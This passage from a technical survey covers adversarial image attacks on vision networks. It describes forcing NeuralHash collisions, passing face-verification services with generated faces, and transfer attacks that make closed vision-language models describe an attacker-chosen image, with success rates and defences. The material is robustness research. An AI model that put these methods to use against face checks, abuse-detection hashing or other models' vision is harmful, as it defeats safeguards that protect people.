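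A failed attack shows only that the search found no match. Showing that no image has the target descriptor requires a proof that covers every valid image, such as the argument about lengths on the sphere. Showing that no image within the budget has it requires a proof only for the images near the source. A Lipschitz constant C can provide this proof, but ruling out a target at distance 1 with ε = 4/255 on a 224 × 224 image requires C to be below about 0.16.

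The cases above differ in how much is known about an exact match.

| Target | Does any valid image match? | Does any image within the budget match? | Did the search find one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2 vector of a real image, ε = 25 | Yes, the target image | Unknown | Typically not |
| Vector with a negative entry, after a ReLU | No | No | It can't |
| Point between two unit-length descriptors | No | No | It can't |
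| Caption vector on CLIP | Unknown | Unknown | No |

Raising the distortion budget ε helps to tell the cases apart. The smallest achievable distance to the target descriptor cannot increase as ε grows, so a search that ends farther from the target with a larger budget must have stalled. If the distance levels off well above zero even when ε covers the whole pixel range, the target may be unreachable, although a search stuck in a poor local minimum would give the same result.

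### Rounding to whole pixel values

An optimiser may find an image with the target descriptor that can't be saved as an ordinary image file because its pixel values are fractional. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, looked at 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two computer vision conferences and found that 88% produced fractional pixel values. They argue that an attacker who uploads a picture has to supply whole-number values, whatever scaling the network applies afterwards. They note that checking for fractional values would be enough to block most of these attacks.

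Rounding to the nearest whole value can erase a faint attack. If every value changes by 0.4 of a step, rounding restores the source image exactly, but a change of 0.6 is rounded up to a full step. Bonnet and colleagues calculate that for changes in a random direction on a 299 × 299 colour image, rounding reduces the total distortion when the root-mean-square change is below about 0.28 of a step.

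The smallest distortions in the Lipschitz calculations are far below that level. An ℓ2 change of 0.0074, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image, is about 0.005 of a step per value, and rounding removes it entirely. For larger distortions of 4 or 10 steps per value, rounding adds an error of at most half a step. The direction of this error is close to random, so most of its effects on the descriptor should cancel.

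*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack, which optimises over fractional pixel values and rounds the result after the search. If the rounded image is too much worse, the attack changes one pixel value at a time, keeping to whole values, to recover the loss. DDN, another attack that Bonnet and colleagues describe, can round at every step.

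Bonnet and colleagues instead use the network's gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down. This allows almost 2ⁿ possible images for n values, many of which may preserve the effect that ordinary rounding destroys.

In the earlier example, a descriptor entry has a derivative of 0.0001, positive or negative, with respect to each of 150,528 pixel values. Changing every value by 0.3 of a step in the right direction moves the entry by 0.018, but rounding to the nearest whole step undoes the entire change. If the attacker instead changes 30% of the values by a full step in the right direction, the entry moves by the same amount and no rounding is needed, but the ℓ2 distortion rises from 0.46 to 0.83.

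## Do these attacks work when the network is partly or wholly hidden?

An attacker who knows a network's layers, but not how the system pools or resizes images, can still match a descriptor closely. If the whole network is hidden, the attacker has to extract it, query it or use other networks as substitutes. Early attacks with substitutes mostly failed, but since 2025 such attacks have often led closed vision-language models to describe the wrong picture. The newer attacks allow fairly large pixel changes, and they are judged by a much looser standard than a close match between descriptors.

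A Lipschitz bound holds whether or not the attacker knows the network, so secrecy can only make a working image harder to find.

### A private query inside a flower

In the privacy tool of Tolias and colleagues, the private photograph is the target image, and the source image is usually a flower. They assumed that the attacker knows the convolutional layers but may not know how the engine pools their grid of pattern strengths into one vector. They used three losses, or measures of mismatch for the search to reduce:

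- The descriptor loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the pooled descriptors. The attacker must know the pooling method and the size at which the engine processes images.
- The activation tensor loss is the mean squared difference between the two grids, position by position. Identical grids give identical descriptors under any pooling method, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the engine uses.
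- The activation histogram loss compares how often each pattern occurs at each strength, wherever it occurs. This covers every pooling method that also ignores position, such as maximum, sum and GeM pooling.

Suppose one pattern has strengths of 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 at four positions in the target image, and 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0.2 at the same positions in the altered image. The histogram loss is zero because both images have the same four strengths, so their maximum (0.9) and sum (1.2) also match. The tensor loss is 0.41 because the strengths are in a different order.

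Matching the positions too, as the tensor loss does, can expose the private photograph. Outlines of the photograph could appear in the altered flower, and a program that reconstructs pictures from the grid recovered the photograph's content. The program could not recover it with the other two losses.

The table gives results for AlexNet on RParis, a collection of Paris landmark images with 70 queries. The score is mean average precision, which is 100 if every relevant image ranks ahead of every irrelevant one.

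| Engine's pooling | Score with the private photograph | Change with GeM descriptor loss | Change with tensor loss | Change with histogram loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeM | 41.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Maximum | 37.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Sum | 32.9 | −4.4 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Regional maximum | 44.1 | −1.2 | 0.0 | −0.7 |

When the attacker guesses the pooling correctly, searching with the altered flower image is as precise as searching with the target. Two searches can be equally precise and still return different results, but the average cosine similarity between the altered image's descriptor and the target's was also 1.000.

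An unknown image size weakens the attack more, because shrinking the image distorts the fine-grained changes to the flower. Tolias and colleagues therefore averaged the loss over several sizes and blurred the image before shrinking it. Against an engine that shrinks images to 512 pixels, the attack using ResNet18 and the histogram loss lost 20.7 of 49.7 points without the blur and 11.9 with it. When the whitening was unknown, the AlexNet attack lost only 0.2 of 47.5 points at full size, but 5.1 of 48.0 at 768 pixels.

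Raising the penalty weight λ from 0 to 10 lowered the average similarity to the target from 0.990 to 0.767 and the distortion from 0.0177 to 0.0008. Tolias and colleagues measure distortion as the squared change averaged over all pixel values, so these figures correspond to typical changes of about 34 and 7 of the 255 steps. Even at λ = 0, where the private photograph itself would be a perfect solution, a search that starts from the flower finds a match that still looks like the flower.

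These attacks did not carry over to an unknown network. Tolias and colleagues made images that matched their targets on both AlexNet and ResNet18, then used them as queries on VGG16. The score on RParis fell from 54.0 to 6.6, and the losses on three other collections were just as severe.

### Why can an exact match mean little on another network?

Two networks don't share a feature space. Rotating all of one network's descriptors together would change every vector but not the distances between them, so a vector's individual entries have no fixed meaning outside that network. The attacker can only reuse the image on the second network, and that image was selected because it matched the target on the first network with little distortion.

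A linear example shows why a change computed on one network can fail on another. Network A computes 10x₁ + x₂ from three pixel values, and network B computes x₂ + 10x₃. The target image is 0.1 higher than the source at all three values, so each output must rise by 1.1 to match the target's. The smallest change that does this for A is (0.109, 0.011, 0). The same change moves B's output only 1% of the way, because most of the change is in x₁ and B does not depend on x₁.

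Matching A and B together takes a change of (0.108, 0.022, 0.108), which is 41% longer than the change for A alone. With the joint change, a hidden third network that computes 5x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃ would also match exactly, whereas the change for A alone would move it only half the way. The joint attack helps because the third network depends on the same pixel values as A and B. It would have no effect on a network that depends only on a fourth pixel value.

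Measurements on real encoders are consistent with this. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 images to match their targets on one encoder at a time and measured the similarity on others. Images made for a large CLIP encoder reached an average similarity of 0.45 on a smaller CLIP, but only 0.10 to 0.13 on three versions of DINOv2. No pair of encoders exceeded 0.61, and some of that similarity may have existed before the attack.

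Earlier attacks on classifiers had the same problem. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that targeted images got the attacker's chosen label on the network they were made for but rarely on another. Even when that label only had to be among the five most likely, the best success rate on another network was 10%.

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability*, attribute part of the problem to representing the target as a single point in a single layer, as Rozsa and colleagues had done. Success then depends heavily on which target image the attacker picks. Inkawhich and colleagues instead trained small auxiliary networks to estimate, at several layers, how likely the features were to come from the target class, and altered the image to raise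 those estimates.

With ε = 16/255, images made on ResNet-50 by a standard attack on the output layer produced the target label 3.0% of the time on DenseNet-121 and 1.5% of the time on VGG16. Matching five layers in addition to the output raised these rates to 57.9% and 43.5%. The rates are for class labels and don't apply to image search.

Inkawhich and colleagues also tried adding more networks to the output-layer attack. The large gains usually came when the new network was from the hidden network's family, for example when VGG19 joined an attack aimed at VGG16. Tolias and colleagues had no VGG network in their pair, which may be one reason their attack failed on VGG.

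### Hash-based search and Apple's NeuralHash

Many large image collections store short hashes in place of full descriptors. In *You See What I Want You to See*, Xiao and Wang (2021) studied an attacker who doesn't know the network and plants altered images in such a collection so that they come up when people search for a chosen category. Xiao and Wang used random noise to stand in for the differences between networks, reasoning that an altered image that still works with noise added is more likely to work on another network. Attacks designed to survive noise transferred about 1.2 to 3 times as well as the best earlier ones.

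*DiffHash* (2025) guides the attack with text describing the target image, whereas earlier attacks used only its label. Its altered images scored between 61 and 67 on five networks they were not made for, using a retrieval measure on which higher scores are better for the attacker. Unaltered images scored 7 to 9, two older attacks 9 to 12, and four stronger ones 33 to 51.

A network cannot be kept secret when it runs on the user's own device. In 2021 Apple announced NeuralHash, a system for detecting known child abuse images before users upload them to iCloud. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted the network from a Mac, which allowed them to use white-box attacks. The network computes a descriptor with 128 entries. A fixed matrix defines 96 hyperplanes through the feature space, and each bit of the hash records which side of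 one hyperplane the descriptor is on.

To force a collision, the descriptor only has to be on the correct side of all 96 hyperplanes, so it can fall anywhere in a region of feature space and needn't match the target descriptor exactly. The loss that Struppek and colleagues used is zero for every bit that is already correct, so the search works only on the wrong ones.

Apple's list of forbidden hashes is encrypted, so the researchers made a substitute list from 20,580 photographs of dogs. For each of 10,000 ordinary photographs, they targeted the dog hash closest to the photograph's own. This makes the task easier. If hashes were random, the closest of 20,580 would differ in about 30 bits, compared with 48 for a typical pair.

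The attack succeeded on 90.81% of the photographs, after about 1,200 steps on average. It set no limit on pixel changes but penalized changes to the picture's structure. The largest change to any pixel value averaged about 40 out of 255, while the typical change was about 4. Many altered images had patches of false colour, some conspicuous. The search stopped as soon as the hash matched, which leaves the descriptor close to a hyperplane, where a slight further change to the image could undo the match. Struppek and colleagues note that requiring a margin from the hyperplane would make the collisions more robust.

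### A face service that returns scores

Commercial face recognition services keep their networks on their own servers but often return a similarity score for two faces. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) showed that sending 100 face images in one batch can be enough for an attack. The method generates a new face, so there is no source image and no pixel budget. The generated face can differ in apparent gender from the target person and still be accepted by the service as the same person.

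Their argument is geometric. Face descriptors of length 1 lie on a sphere in d dimensions, and the descriptors of people who share an attribute, such as gender, include a smaller sphere of dimension k. The squared cosine similarity between a random target and the closest point on the smaller sphere averages k/d. With d = 512 and k = 100, this is about 0.2, or an angle of about 64°. Face systems typically accept angles up to a threshold of at most 70°, so a point with the wrong attribute can be close enough to pass.

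The attacker can't see the service's vectors, but the scores show how similar the target is to each of a fixed set of reference faces. Kim and colleagues conjecture that these relations mean nearly the same thing on every well-trained face network, even though the vectors differ. They tested this with 10,000 random sets of scores, using two different networks to turn each set into a pair of faces and a third to compare them. The third network accepted almost all the pairs as the same person when the reference faces were chosen for a shared attribute, but hardly any when the references were images of random pixels.

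On Amazon's CompareFaces service, more than 93% of the generated faces passed at the default threshold of 0.8. Up to 13.7% scored above 0.99, a stricter threshold than Amazon suggests for law enforcement. The attacker chooses all 100 images in advance, so a defence that looks for a long series of queries, each adjusted to the last answer, would not detect the attack. Without the scores, some faces failed consistently, and the same faces also failed with ordinary gradient attacks transferred from another network.

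### Closed vision-language models

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let users send pictures to their models but don't release the vision encoders. An attacker can match the target image's features on open encoders and hope the closed model also detects the target. For years this rarely worked. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, tested several older attacks on GPT-4o, and the best succeeded 42% of the time. When these attacks failed, the model often described the picture as blurry or abstract, so it had detected a disturbance but not the target.

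At each step, M-Attack compares a different random crop of the altered image with the target and averages the similarity over three CLIP encoders. The tests used 100 pairs of images and ε = 16/255. The closed model described both the altered image and the target, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating above 0.3 counted as a success.

By this measure, M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% on o1 and 78% on Gemini 2.0, but only 29% on Claude 3.5 and 37% on Claude 3.7. The measure is lenient, as only 13% of GPT-4o's descriptions contained all the keywords that people had assigned to the target.

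In *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025) raised the success threshold to 0.5 and used 1,000 pairs, with the same pixel budget. M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 60.3%. Their method, FOA-Attack, also matches the encoders' patch vectors, after grouping similar patches. Its success rate was 75.1% on GPT-4o, 77.3% on GPT-4.1 and 53.4% on Gemini 2.0, but only 11.9% on Claude 3.5 and 15.8% on Claude 3.7.

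#### Why crops help

Li and colleagues found that matching the whole altered image to the whole target gave the highest similarity on the open encoders but the lowest success on the closed models. Optimising against the same view every time can produce details that work only for that view. A transformer's patches lie on a fixed grid, so shifting the picture by a few pixels changes what every patch contains. A closed model may resize the image or use a different grid, and cropping imitates that difference.

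But a single random crop gives a very noisy gradient. Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients from two crops had a cosine similarity below 0.1 when their shared area was less than 80% of their combined area. They treat each gradient as a part common to all crops plus a part specific to one crop. If the common part has length 1 and the specific parts have length 5 and are unrelated to each other, two single-crop gradients have a cosine similarity of about 1/26, or 0.04. Averaging over ten crops shrinks the specific part by a factor of √10, which raises the similarity between two such averages to about 0.29.

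M-Attack-V2 averages over ten crops and also aims at a few images similar to the target. The measured similarity between successive gradients rose from almost zero to about 0.2, which makes the search on the open encoders steadier. No theorem guarantees that the common direction works on a closed model, but there is experimental evidence that it does. Using one crop instead of ten lowered success from 68% to 57% on GPT-6 Astra and from 58% to 44% on GPT-6 Luna.

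#### Why several encoders help

The best substitute depends on the closed model being attacked. Zhao and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 with different sets of open encoders and got these success rates at ε = 16/255.

| Open encoders | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two DINOv2 encoders | 91% | 5% | 81% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
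| Two CLIP encoders, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| Four CLIP encoders with mixed patch sizes | 99% | 67% | 97% |

Claude 3.7 looked robust until the attack used substitute encoders with large patches, so a low success rate with one set of substitutes is weak evidence that a model is robust. Claude's own encoder may resemble the large-patch ones, but nobody outside Anthropic can check. An attacker who can't tell which encoder to imitate does nearly as well by matching a mixture of encoders.

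#### How do recent models fare?

Zhao and colleagues also attacked six closed models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 generations, using 100 image pairs, ε = 16/255 and the lenient threshold of 0.3. The last column adds DINOv2 and the small vision-language model InternVL3-1B to the four CLIP encoders.

| Closed model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, two more models |
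|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 44% | 60% | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 45% | 61% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 22% | 76% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 87% | 97% | 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 92% | 95% | 99% |

Newer models are not consistently harder to attack. M-Attack's success rate fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 37% on Claude 3.7 to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Different language models scored the older and newer results, which could explain part of these changes but hardly all of them.

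Complete matches are again much rarer. With four encoders, M-Attack-V2 got every keyword into the description 20% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The success rate depends strongly on the pixel budget, given here in steps of 255 for M-Attack-V2 with four encoders.

| ε | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 20% | 19% | 57% | 20% |
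| 8 | 44% | 51% | 49% | 98% | 69% |
| 16 | 68% | 64% | 58% | 100% | 94% |

The last row repeats the conditions of the previous table, but GPT-6 Luna's figure is 58% instead of 76%, so small differences between attacks mean little with 100 pairs. On 1,000 pairs, M-Attack-V2 reached 53%, 52% and 61% on the three GPT-6 models, and no earlier attack exceeded 36%.

Attacks with a hidden encoder seem to need larger pixel changes. With full knowledge of CaffeNet, Sabour and colleagues covered about two thirds of the distance to the target at ε = 5. The comparison is loose because the networks and the measures of success differ.

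Rankings of the attacks also differ between studies. In *SGHA-Attack* (2026), M-Attack hit the target 23.1% of the time on the open model UniDiffuser, compared with 51.9% for AdvDiffVLM, which Jia and colleagues had found nearly useless on every model they tried. Zhao and colleagues measured a success rate of at most 4% for SGHA-Attack on the six closed models, but this may understate its strength because they had to replace some reference images that its developers had not released.

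#### Reasoning, image cleaning and human viewers

Longer reasoning gives little protection. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% of images against OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model sometimes zoomed in on a suspicious area but still described something close to the target. Against GPT-5, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Jia and colleagues suggest that models with and without reasoning share a vision encoder, so the reasoning starts from features that are already wrong.

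Cleaning the image before the model processes it can greatly reduce the attack's success. When Zhao and colleagues saved the images as medium-quality JPEGs, M-Attack-V2 still succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-4o, 68% on Claude 3.7 and 82% on Gemini 2.5. They also tried DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model. A light setting reduced success to 72%, 20% and 56%, respectively, and a strong one reduced it to 8% or less on all three. The strong setting comes close to generating a new image, so it may also remove details that an honest user needs. An attacker who knows about the cleaning could include it in the search, but the researchers did not test this.

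People looking for altered images identified only 42% of M-Attack-V2's images as altered at ε = 16/255 and 27% at 8/255. They correctly judged 98% and 93% of the untouched images, respectively, to be unaltered.
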